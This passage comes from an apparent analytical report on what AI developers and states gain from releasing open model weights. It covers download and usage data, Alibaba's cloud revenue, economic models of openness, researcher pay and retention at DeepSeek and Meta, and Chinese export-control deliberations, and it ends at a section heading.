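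Small models account for most downloads. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights make up 83 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, while models with more than 100 billion make up 1 percent. One small tool that helps software search text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Lambert and Brand exclude tools of that kind but still find that models with under 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. People can run models of that size on their own machines, so most of these downloads probably lead to no hosting sales.

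To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a strong competitor of similar size and the same age:

relative adoption = model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age.

A score above 1 means the model is doing better than the tenth-ranked one. The measure corrects for size and overall market growth, but it can't distinguish a test server from a business.

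Published derivatives, models that people make from another model and upload, show more commitment than downloads do. But most companies have no reason to publish a model adapted for their own product, and many published derivatives are experiments that nobody uses.

Marketplaces such as OpenRouter record the tokens that models process, a measure closer to revenue because it reflects actual use. Lambert and Brand had OpenRouter data on only the ten most used open models each month. A developer whose use is spread over many models, as Alibaba's is, may therefore look less popular than it is, and a share of zero means only that none of its models reached the top ten.

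Downloads and token usage can rank models very differently. Qwen leads in downloads, but DeepSeek had up to 75.6 percent of the recorded open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2 percent of those tokens by January 2026, about a month after its release, without a comparable rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data they have correlate strongly with downloads, but this example suggests that the correlation is weak for large new models, which matter most for this report.

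### Qwen and Alibaba's cloud sales

Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and that outsiders had made more than 300,000 derivatives of them. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026 up to August and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Downloads from ModelScope may explain some of the difference. Hugging Face's figures are better for comparing developers because it counts everyone's models the same way. By its count, Google had 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, according to Constellation Research.

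Qwen's lead looks smaller when the derivatives are separated by type. Hugging Face published this breakdown in June 2026:

| Developer of the original model | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 74,703 |
| Meta (two accounts) | 14,849 | 33,112 | 52,934 |

An adapter is a small file that changes a model's behavior when loaded with it. Fine-tuning usually means training the model itself further. Adapters are much cheaper to make, and they account for 70 percent of the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta and Google both have more fine-tuned models than Alibaba, although many of Meta's are based on older models. Counting derivatives therefore overstates how many people have invested heavily in Qwen compared with its rivals.

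Alibaba's accounts do not show how much of its cloud growth comes from Qwen. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, revenue from AI-related products reached 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion), at least doubling from a year earlier for the thirteenth quarter in a row, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. The cloud division's total revenue rose 53 percent, to 60.97 billion yuan. Regular revenue from outside customers rose 67 percent, which Alibaba attributed largely to AI-related products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

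Alibaba doesn't report sales by model. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) notes that the company can charge for access to models such as Qwen and for the computing power customers use to train and run their own systems. A customer who rents chips to run a different model adds to Alibaba's AI sales, but those sales have nothing to do with Qwen's release. Alibaba would also have sold more computing power during an AI boom even if it had kept every Qwen model closed.

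Alibaba's accounts help to set a ceiling on its gain from open release. AI-related revenue of $2.67 billion a quarter is about $10.7 billion a year. If AI products earn the cloud division's operating margin of 14.5 percent, they make about $1.55 billion a year in operating profit. Each 1 percent of AI revenue that depends on open release then adds about $15 million a year to that profit. If the share is between 2 and 10 percent, the gain is between $30 million and $155 million a year.

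The margin may overstate how profitable the business is, because the cost of new equipment reduces reported profit only gradually. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent to 50.48 billion yuan in the quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. The division that runs the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because of the cost of answering users' requests. Estimates of the gains from open release should exclude that loss, because Alibaba would pay the same bill if it ran the app on a closed model.

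### How openness can both keep and lose a customer

Xu and colleagues' model, which came up earlier as a warning against treating release as a simple yes or no, also explains when adoption leads to dependence. It has an established developer (the incumbent), a company that builds a product on its model (the deployer), and a later competitor (the entrant). They act in this order:

1. The incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be.
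2. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes a better product, and people use it more.
3. The entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the incumbent sets its terms for the second period.
4. The deployer chooses one of the two models and adapts it.

Let η be the incumbent's openness in the first period, w its fee, θ the deployer's revenue per unit of use, and c a number that sets the cost of adaptation. Doing an amount of work Q costs the deployer cQ² / (1 + η), so it does the most profitable amount:

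Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

A lower fee or a more open model leads to more work and more use. More use brings the incumbent more fees and also teaches the deployer's staff how that particular model behaves. If the deployer stays in the second period, this experience divides its adaptation cost by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much its staff learn that applies only to the incumbent's model. If it leaves, it can reuse the tools, settings and methods that the incumbent published, which divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η. The two developers' other terms are the same by then, so the deployer stays if

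kQ ≥ η.

Openness therefore helps the incumbent by increasing Q and helps its rival by increasing η. The incumbent's best strategy depends on k, and Xu and colleagues call the three possibilities Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, the incumbent chooses full openness and charges the high fee, and the deployer then leaves. In Defend, it keeps the deployer by restricting openness while charging the high fee. In Dominate, it keeps the deployer by charging the low fee, which allows more openness.

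The formulas give the following results with the values that Xu and colleagues use in one illustration (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). The last column gives the incumbent's best profit if it reveals nothing in the first period:

| k | Best strategy | Openness | Profit | Profit if closed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
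| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

The units are arbitrary, but the differences can be compared. The incumbent gains 1.5 from openness when the deployer learns little, 1.3 when it learns a moderate amount and 2.2 when it learns a lot. So even a developer that expects to lose its customers can gain from openness if it collects enough in fees before they leave.

That condition is a problem for open weights. Xu and colleagues assume that only the incumbent sells its AI model, so it can choose the high fee. Once the weights are public, hosting firms can undercut that fee unless the licence stops them. The paper cites Alibaba as an example of the incumbent, but Alibaba has much less control over the price of an Apache-licensed model than the paper's incumbent does. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two developers' products are equally capable, whereas real customers often leave because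 a rival's model is better.

Counts of downloads or derivatives cannot measure k because, as Xu and colleagues note, differences in quality, related products and marketing can produce the same patterns of use. They suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing each team's cost of completing new tasks to the same standard on that model and on a rival's. If practice cuts costs equally on both, the experience is portable and does not tie the customer to the developer.

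### Which developers choose to release

Qiu and colleagues study the earlier question of whether a developer opens its model at all. In their theoretical model, a developer works with a specialist that improves its AI model's performance from α₀ to α₁. If the AI model is closed, the developer takes a share δ of the revenue. If it is fully open, the developer collects no revenue but gains a reputation worth ε for each unit of final performance.

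Leaving regulation aside, a fully open model earns the developer εα₁ − α₀, because the work of releasing it costs α₀. The specialist improves an open model by (1 − c)/2, where c is now the cost of running a model for each unit of performance. A nearly closed model gets almost no improvement and earns the developer about (δ − c)α₀. Suppose that ε and δ are both 0.5 and c is 0.1:

- A weak developer, with α₀ = 0.1, makes about 0.18 by opening its model and 0.04 by keeping it closed.
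- A strong developer, with α₀ = 1, loses about 0.28 by opening and makes 0.4 by staying closed.

With these values, opening is better than staying closed only when α₀ is below 0.25. Qiu and colleagues also consider partial openness, which a developer prefers when both its model and its reputational gain are modest. They give Google's release of its weaker models as an example.

The prediction also fits OpenAI and Meta, but it follows partly from the equations' assumptions that the cost of release rises with performance and that the specialist's improvement stays the same size however good the model is. In practice, documentation and safety work for a model probably cost far less than the model can earn. The equations also leave out fees from hosting firms and shortages of chips, which is probably why they don't explain Moonshot, a company that publishes its strongest model. The most useful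 result for an estimate is that outside improvements and reputation matter most to a developer whose model would sell badly by itself.

### How easily users switch

The developers that led in 2023 and 2024 have since lost most of their share of new derivatives, which suggests that adoption did not create lasting dependence. Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 all European developers together accounted for 4 percent. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent over the next 18 months. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

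OpenRouter customers left Llama even faster. Meta's models accounted for 37.4 percent of the recorded open-model tokens in January 2025, but by August none of them was in the top ten. Lambert and Brand date the collapse to the release of Llama 4 that April. Customers' experience with Llama didn't keep them from leaving after a disappointing new version.

Some users stayed with Llama, which still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives even though Meta released few models. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026. But people who run an old model themselves pay Meta nothing. The AI Wire reports that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, so people can keep using a model for years without helping its developer sell the next one.

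Newcomers without an existing community can also win users. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and by spring 2026 its few open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's combined. On Lambert and Brand's measure of relative adoption, gpt-oss-120b scored 19 a week after its release and 20 after six months. DeepSeek V3.2, which is in a different size class, stayed below 1.

These scores fit Lambert's observation that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, though Z.ai's GLM-5 is an exception, having also scored 20 after a month. Where the pattern holds, it is evidence against dependence, because many people who adopted gpt-oss had presumably been using Qwen or Llama. They may have trusted OpenAI's name, or their employers may have ruled out Chinese models. Either way, a developer's nationality and reputation affect how many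 users a release attracts, so an estimate for Meta shouldn't use Alibaba's adoption rate, or the reverse.

Lambert's publication, Interconnects, argues that Qwen's advantage would take a year or more to unwind. Qwen held at least 40 percent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, but it also kept publishing good models in many sizes. Until Alibaba publishes a weak model or stops publishing, it will be unclear whether developers depend on Qwen or keep choosing it for its quality. Llama's decline is the best available guide to what would happen then.

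The licence may affect adoption too. Hugging Face's August report attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to The AI Wire. Lambert thinks licences haven't determined which models people adopt so far, but he calls Meta's complicated terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back. If he is right about the risk, a developer that adds fees to its licence should assume fewer future users in its estimate.

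Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, may make switching models even easier. They can do much of the testing and rewriting that switching requires, and some already fetch models from Hugging Face themselves. A 2024 estimate of switching costs is probably too high for 2026.

### What Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face can show

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. The price is evidence that access to developers can be valuable, since Nvidia presumably expects to gain at least that much from owning the site where many of them find models.

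Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is very weak evidence of what a developer gains by publishing any one model. Hugging Face's users come for everybody's models, so its owner keeps them when they switch from Llama to Qwen, but Llama's developer loses them. Nvidia also bought a working business with staff, software and paid services, and it may hope to steer users toward its own chips, which a model developer without a chip business could not do.

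Suppose that half of the price was for the developer community, and that Qwen accounts for a tenth of what draws developers to the site. Qwen's contribution would then be worth about $650 million, but that value would go to Nvidia rather than Alibaba, which can't sell the community or charge for access to it. The $650 million would also be a one-time value, so it couldn't be added to Alibaba's yearly cloud profits.

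The purchase may also affect the evidence, because Nvidia publishes open models and will own the company whose counts are used to rank them against everyone else's. Independent records, such as the daily ones that Lambert and Brand keep, will become more useful as a check on those counts.

### Estimating the gain from adoption

A usable estimate multiplies four numbers:

yearly gain = adopters × share who become customers × yearly profit per customer × share of those customers who would not have come without the release.

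An estimate should count adopters as organisations rather than downloads. Analysts can count the separate accounts that publish derivatives, then allow for the many users who publish nothing. The developer's sales records can show how many of its customers used an open model first, and its accounts give a rough profit per customer. The hardest figure to find is the share of those customers who came because of the open release. Alibaba could estimate it by comparing the number of new cloud customers after an open release with the number after an API-only launch, such as Qwen3-Max, but an outsider has to guess.

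These invented figures for Qwen show how quickly the guesses multiply:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using Qwen | 100,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who become customers | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Yearly profit per customer | $5,000 | $14,500 | $20,000 |
| Share who came because of the release | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Yearly gain | $1 million | $29 million | $480 million |

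Alibaba's accounts help narrow the range. A gain of $480 million would mean that about 31 percent of its AI-related revenue depends on open release, which is hard to believe because that revenue includes renting out chips for other purposes. The middle estimate implies about 2 percent. The low and high cases also require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely in the tens of millions than at either end.

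The total gain also depends on how long the extra customers stay. If their number halves every nine months, as Llama's share of derivatives did, a release brings in about 13 months of profit at its starting rate, or $31 million in the middle case. Paying customers may leave more slowly than hobbyists, which would raise the total.

The amount a buyer must replace depends on whether it wants Alibaba to withhold one model or stop publishing models altogether. If Alibaba withholds one model, most users can carry on with earlier Qwen releases, and if only 30 percent of the gain disappears, the loss is about $9 million. If Alibaba promises never to publish again, it loses around $29 million a year for as long as Qwen would have kept its position. The value of any outside improvements is added to these sums, but sales already counted as direct API sales are not, because many come from the same customers.

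## Recruiting and keeping researchers

An open release can also help a lab hire and keep researchers, who value recognition from other specialists. Those specialists can test and adapt an open model, but must rely on a closed lab's own account of much of its work. Job applicants can judge a lab by testing its open model too. If a release persuades good researchers to accept lower pay, or to stay when a rival offers more, the money saved is part of the lab's gain from the release.

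### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave two interviews to Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports the one from May 2023, before DeepSeek had released a model. Liang planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even the maker of a small app could use large models cheaply. He wanted recruits with passion and solid basic skills, and thought experience mattered less. Asked whether the project was mad, he compared it to programmers contributing code to open-source projects even when tired after a long day.

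By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had published its V2 model and set off a price war in China. The interviewer asked how the company could protect itself if it gave its innovations away. As translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang answers that a closed model's lead is temporary, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thinks the lasting advantage is a team that has built up know-how and can keep innovating. He says that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and that researchers feel accomplished when others follow their work. He calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and says it earns the company respect.

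Even a few months' lead can be worth a lot to a company that sells access to its models, and Liang himself said of Nvidia's chips that copying takes time and money even when there are no secrets. DeepSeek gave up little by publishing in 2024 mainly because it wasn't trying to earn much from its API.

Liang Wenfeng's claim about staff is harder to check, because he also gives other explanations for DeepSeek's appeal. When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could remain the first choice for people working on large models, he said that it was tackling the hardest problems, and didn't mention openness. He added that anyone on the team could use its computers without approval. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports that employees have no overtime or performance targets. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked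 minutes of a May 2026 meeting with investors, reports that they also choose their own research for about half their working time. A researcher might accept lower pay for any of these things, and DeepSeek could offer all of them even if its models were closed.

At the same meeting, Liang said that openness gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). He also recalled that employees cheered in the company's group chat when he cut a model's price by three quarters. They evidently care how many people use their work, but a cheap API can attract users as well as open weights can. DeepSeek did not respond when 刘 (2026) asked it to confirm the record of the meeting for *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. Liang was also raising money at the time, so he had reason to present his team as loyal.

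### How to price something people like about a job

Economists estimate the value of a job attribute by how much pay people give up to have it. If a researcher turns down $1 million a year at a closed lab for $850,000 at an otherwise identical lab that publishes its models, publication is worth at least $150,000 a year to that researcher.

Comparing average salaries at open and closed labs can give the wrong answer, because the best researchers often get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist has an offer of $100,000 from a firm that lets her publish papers and one of $130,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker scientist earns $80,000 at a firm that doesn't allow publishing. If the strong scientist takes the $100,000 offer, the person who can publish earns 25 percent more than the person who can't, even though she gave up 23 percent of her possible pay in order to publish.

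Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing offers to the same person. He studied postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers before they accepted one. In its simplest form, the comparison is

ln(wᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + βSᵢⱼ + γXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the salary that employer j offers scientist i. The term aᵢ, called a fixed effect, stands for everything about the scientist that affects all of her offers, such as ability. Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the employer allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, Xᵢⱼ stands for other features of the job, and eᵢⱼ is chance. Subtracting one of a scientist's offers from another removes aᵢ, so only scientists whose offers differ in whether they allow publishing help to estimate β.

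Stern found that firms that let their employees publish paid 25 percent less on average (β = ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29). The negative relationship held when he excluded academic jobs, but it depended critically on the fixed effects, so it is unlikely to appear in ordinary salary data. The 25 percent figure is a rough guide because it comes from the working paper. The abstract of the journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reports a negative relationship without a figure.

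Firms that allow publishing may also offer more interesting projects or more time for research. Unless the analyst can measure those differences, the method will count their value as part of the value of publishing. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

### What a lab of 200 researchers might save

Suppose that a lab employs 200 researchers who could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere, and that they accept 15 percent less because it publishes its models. The lab saves

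200 × $1,000,000 × 0.15 = $30 million a year.

If $1 million is instead what the lab pays after the discount, its researchers could each earn about $1.18 million elsewhere, and the lab saves about $35 million.

The 15 percent is an invented figure, and a percentage measured on biologists may not apply to people who earn far more. A biologist who gives up 25 percent of a $60,000 salary to be able to publish loses $15,000. The lab would save only $3 million if AI researchers gave up the same dollar amount, but $50 million if they gave up the same percentage. People with high incomes can afford to give up more for work they are proud of, so the lab would probably save well over $3 million.

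Keeping everyone after the lab stops releasing could cost more than the $30 million a year it had been saving. Suppose 150 researchers value release at $150,000 a year and the other 50 at $300,000. Giving each researcher a raise equal to that value would cost $37.5 million a year. If everyone had to get the same raise, it would have to be $300,000, for a total of $60 million. The lab could also raise everyone's pay by $150,000, let the 50 leave and replace them with equally good people who don't mind working on closed models. That would cost $30 million a year plus hiring costs.

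Release may also make recruits easier to find. If ten hires a year come from people who have already built on the lab's models, and the lab saves $200,000 in recruiters' fees and managers' time on each, it saves another $2 million a year.

On the other hand, openness makes a lab's staff easier for rivals to find, because papers and technical reports usually list the contributors. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It listed eight contributors, all of whom later left Google. If rivals offered the 200 researchers 5 percent more because their work is visible, matching those offers would cost the lab an extra $10 million a year and cut its saving from $30 million to $20 million.

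### Meta's pay offers in 2025

Shweta Khajuria, the analyst who praised the release of Llama in 2024, expected it to attract talented staff. In mid-2025 Meta was still publishing its leading models, but it was clearly paying some researchers far more than was usual even in AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that June that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving one, and Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate.

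Meta's enormous offers to researchers in 2025 suggest that Llama didn't give it a large advantage in hiring, which should have let it pay less than its closed rivals. But openness may still have reduced what Meta had to offer. The offers may have been high for other reasons, since Llama 4 had disappointed users that April and the recruits had to leave colleagues at stronger labs. If a researcher would have joined Meta for $50 million when it published its models and $60 million when it didn't, openness would have saved Meta $10 million, but outsiders would have seen only an enormous offer.

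The recruits do not seem to have valued open release highly. In July 2025, while Meta was still hiring, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The group he was assembling then built Muse Spark, which Meta launched as a closed model. People who join a lab after a warning like that probably don't demand much extra pay to work on closed models, but they may differ from the people who stayed away because of it.

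### Departures from open and closed labs

Prominent people have left both labs that release their models' weights and labs that don't. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, announced his departure in March 2026, the day after he learned of a plan to split up his team, according to OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다*. Yann LeCun, who had argued inside Meta for an open Llama, left in late 2025 to found his own company, months before Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Google keeps its strongest models closed, and Demis Hassabis, who led its AI research, resigned in August 2026, ChinaTalk reports.

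More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. These counts don't show the rate of turnover without the size of each team. If Seed had 1,500 people, 70 departures would be under 5 percent of the team, while four departures from a team of 150 would be nearly 3 percent. Journalists may also not hear of every departure.

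DeepSeek allows a better comparison because it published its leading models throughout, while its pay changed. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) names four researchers who left in the months before the company's first outside funding. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent late that year, Ruan Chong to the self-driving company DeepRoute in January 2026 and Guo Daya to ByteDance in April. After the funding, DeepSeek gave staff share options, and reports of departures almost stopped. According to 刘, Liang told investors that keeping the team together was the one interest he could not give up, and that the options had largely removed the risk of losing the team.

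The options are probably worth far more than any likely pay discount. If options covered 2 percent of DeepSeek at its valuation of about $74 billion, 300 employees would hold an average of about $4.9 million each. Spread over four years, that is about $1.2 million a year, or about eight times the $150,000 each researcher gives up in the example.

However, a few quiet months don't prove that the options solved the problem. DeepSeek's new investors also have reason not to lure its staff away. 冯 notes that the lists of contributors to DeepSeek's papers showed fairly low turnover among its core researchers even before the funding. Openness may have helped keep most of them, but rivals still hired some of the best known.

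There is also little sign that DeepSeek pays badly. It once advertised internships at 5,500 yuan a day, roughly $800, according to HK01's *美國與其爭吵為何沒留住楊植麟 不如想想梁文峰為何未去歐美留學*. DeepSeek might have had to offer more, say 6,500 yuan, if its models were closed, but only competing offers to the same interns could show that.

Any saving on pay will shrink if researchers become easier to find. Liang told investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary and that such shortages usually end within two or three years, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of the unconfirmed recording. If pay at the hypothetical lab halved, the same 15 percent discount would save it $15 million a year. But the shortage hasn't ended for the best specialists, whose pay in China reached 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year by November 2026,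 according to ChinaTechNews.

DeepSeek is also shifting its hiring toward engineers. Its core team had about 150 members in early 2025, and its total staff had passed 300 by the release of its V4 model in 2026, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. The roughly 150 jobs it advertised that September were all for engineers with two to ten years of experience, and none were in research. Engineers who keep a service running have less to publish than researchers, so they will probably give up less pay to work at an open lab.

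### Publishing papers but not weights

A lab can publish papers without releasing its weights. Stern measured the value of being allowed to publish, so the wage discount he found applies directly to papers and only by analogy to weights. Liang spoke of open source and papers together and did not say how much each matters to his staff.

Much of DeepSeek's recognition for V2 came from its paper. According to the introduction to the 2024 ChinaTalk interview, the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought it might be the best paper of the year. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used the paper's training set-up for his own models. DeepSeek could have won this praise without publishing the weights, though some readers would have doubted its results. Few outsiders can afford to train a large model from a paper's description, so published weights make the claims far easier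 to check.

Releasing weights also lets other people use researchers' work. Gu Quanquan's team at ByteDance had a paper accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but the company did not turn the team's biology models into products. OhmyNews presents the lack of products as the background to his departure in June 2026. If that is right, papers alone did not satisfy him, but a successful closed product might have.

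A survey could separate papers from weights by asking researchers what pay they would accept in four jobs that differ only in what the lab publishes. With invented answers, the results might look like this:

| What the lab publishes | Pay each researcher would accept | Yearly saving on 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | none |
| Papers only | $890,000 | $22 million |
| Weights only | $920,000 | $16 million |
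| Papers and weights | $850,000 | $30 million |

Releasing weights saves $16 million at a lab that publishes nothing else, but only a further $8 million at a lab that already publishes papers, because recognition for weights and recognition for papers partly substitute for each other. Actual competing job offers would be better evidence than a survey.

The right figure depends on whether the lab would keep publishing papers after closing its models. If it would, only the $8 million is a gain from releasing weights, a little over a quarter of the total. A quarter to a third seems a reasonable guess for real labs too, because papers carry researchers' names and models mostly carry the company's. But a lab that closes its models to sell access may also stop publishing papers, since rivals can learn from them how to train a model more cheaply. In that case, the full $30 million is a gain from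 releasing weights.

A buyer can therefore lower the price by letting the lab keep publishing papers. The lab would then need $8 million a year instead of $30 million to make up for what it loses in recruiting. But papers can help others build the capability the buyer is worried about, so the agreement might have to bar the lab from publishing some methods.

DeepSeek probably saves less than the hypothetical lab. If it has 150 researchers who could each earn $500,000 elsewhere, and they accept 5 to 15 percent less, it saves roughly $4 million to $11 million a year by publishing papers and weights. The weights alone would account for about $1 million to $4 million of that.

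Liang may put a much higher value on openness than this. He reportedly told investors that if the team stayed stable he would certainly achieve AGI, or AI with human-level general ability. If he believes that losing the core team would halve DeepSeek's $74 billion value, and that publishing weights lowers the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point each year, he would value release at $37 million a year to the company's owners. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, but his price depends on what he believes. The buyer could offer to pay the staff instead. Divided among 150 researchers, $37 million is almost $250,000 each per year, which might do more to keep them than publishing weights would.

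## What states gain: prestige, influence and independence

A release can benefit a country in ways that bring the developer no money. Liang Wenfeng decides what openness is worth to DeepSeek, but the Chinese government could stop a release he wanted or press for one he didn't.

A state's gain, like a firm's, depends on the best alternative, which for a state is usually the same model, kept closed and sold abroad by the same company. The gain has several parts:

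state's gain = change in its firms' profits + prestige + influence + independence − added harm to the country.

Much of what people credit to openness comes from having a strong model at all, so it appears under both options and cancels out.

### What the three gains consist of

Prestige is the value a country puts on being admired by others. Citizens may enjoy it for its own sake, and leaders may use it to attract investment or to look stronger in negotiations. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success showed that China was closer behind the United States than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. A closed model with the same test scores and low price would have given much of that impression. But outsiders could download DeepSeek's R1 and check it, which made the results harder to dismiss.

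The gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights can help isolate the effect of openness on sales, and it could do the same for prestige. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and its open release were too short for most opinion polls, but an analyst could count daily news stories and web searches. According to AKE's *China* (2026), a note from a risk consultancy, independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several tests, a rank it would have earned even if its weights had not been published.

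Influence is the ability to change what other governments and companies choose. It can work through technical standards, which are the shared formats, interfaces and tests that let products work together. If a country's designs become the standard, its firms don't have to adapt their products, and its engineers know the rules before anyone else does. An analyst can count how many proposals a country's firms submit to standards bodies and how many are adopted. But China was already submitting many proposals before it had any leading open models, so an analyst can't tell from the counts alone how much influence came from releasing weights.

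It is unclear how much open weights help a state set technical standards. Many AI companies, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its closed models, which is one of the most widely copied standards in the industry. Llama's release did lead to a standard, because a volunteer project to run Meta's model on ordinary computers produced GGUF, the file format in which people share thousands of versions of Qwen. But the United States gained little from GGUF, because Chinese models use it as freely as American ones.

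A state can also gain influence when other countries build on its models. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, built earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on American open models and moved to Qwen in November 2025. MBZUAI, a university founded by Abu Dhabi's government, also used Qwen as the base for K2 Think, a reasoning model unrelated to Moonshot's K2. These projects are evidence that Chinese models have reached foreign governments, but not that either government changed a policy in China's favour. AI Singapore could also replace Qwen, as it replaced the American models.

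Openness brings a country goodwill and familiarity, but it also leaves the country with little leverage over users who have already downloaded its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Washington could do this because the models ran on servers that an American company controlled. Beijing can't cut off a copy of Qwen that is already running in Singapore. It can only hold back the next version.

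Some people expect Chinese models to spread Beijing's political views, and Webster notes that developers build some political discipline into the weights. But users can train much of it out, as Perplexity, an American search company, did with R1 in February 2025 before publishing the resulting model.

Independence is protection against a foreign supplier that raises its prices, changes its terms or stops selling. The June order is the best evidence so far that this danger is real. But an open release often gives the most independence to a country other than the one that made the model. Chinese companies can use a Chinese model whether or not its developer publishes the weights, while a company in India or Brazil that downloads the weights has a model that nobody can take away.

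Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance each year of losing access to foreign models, which would cost it €3 billion before it found replacements. The expected loss is €60 million a year. A good domestic model with closed weights would reduce the cost of losing access to €1 billion, and the expected loss to €20 million a year. If the developer also published the weights, more hospitals and small firms would already be running the model, and the cost would fall to €800 million, or an expected €16 million a year. In this invented example, having the domestic model is worth €40 million a year, and publishing its weights adds only €4 million.

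### Xi's speech and the talks on limits

Xi Jinping's call for openness at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 is the usual evidence that Beijing values open release. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Xi offered four views on international AI development, and the one after openness was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster adds that the phrase translated as "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, where it referred to sharing technology in general.

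Earlier in the month that Xi spoke, Reuters had reported that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was already meeting AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an analysis of the report, notes that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that two of the sources thought any limits might apply only to future models.

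OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* suggests that security was not the only motive. It reports that regulators wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. Meta had recently tried to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal, which was signed in December 2025. Regulators also discussed whether to bar foreigners from downloading weights while still letting overseas customers pay for access.

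Moonshot published K3's weights about three weeks after the Reuters report. Both of Webster's pieces point out that the government can stop a Chinese company from doing that, so its failure to act suggests that officials thought the risk acceptable. This is weaker evidence than a deliberate approval, because ministries move slowly and may not have agreed on a policy in time.

### Announcement No. 48

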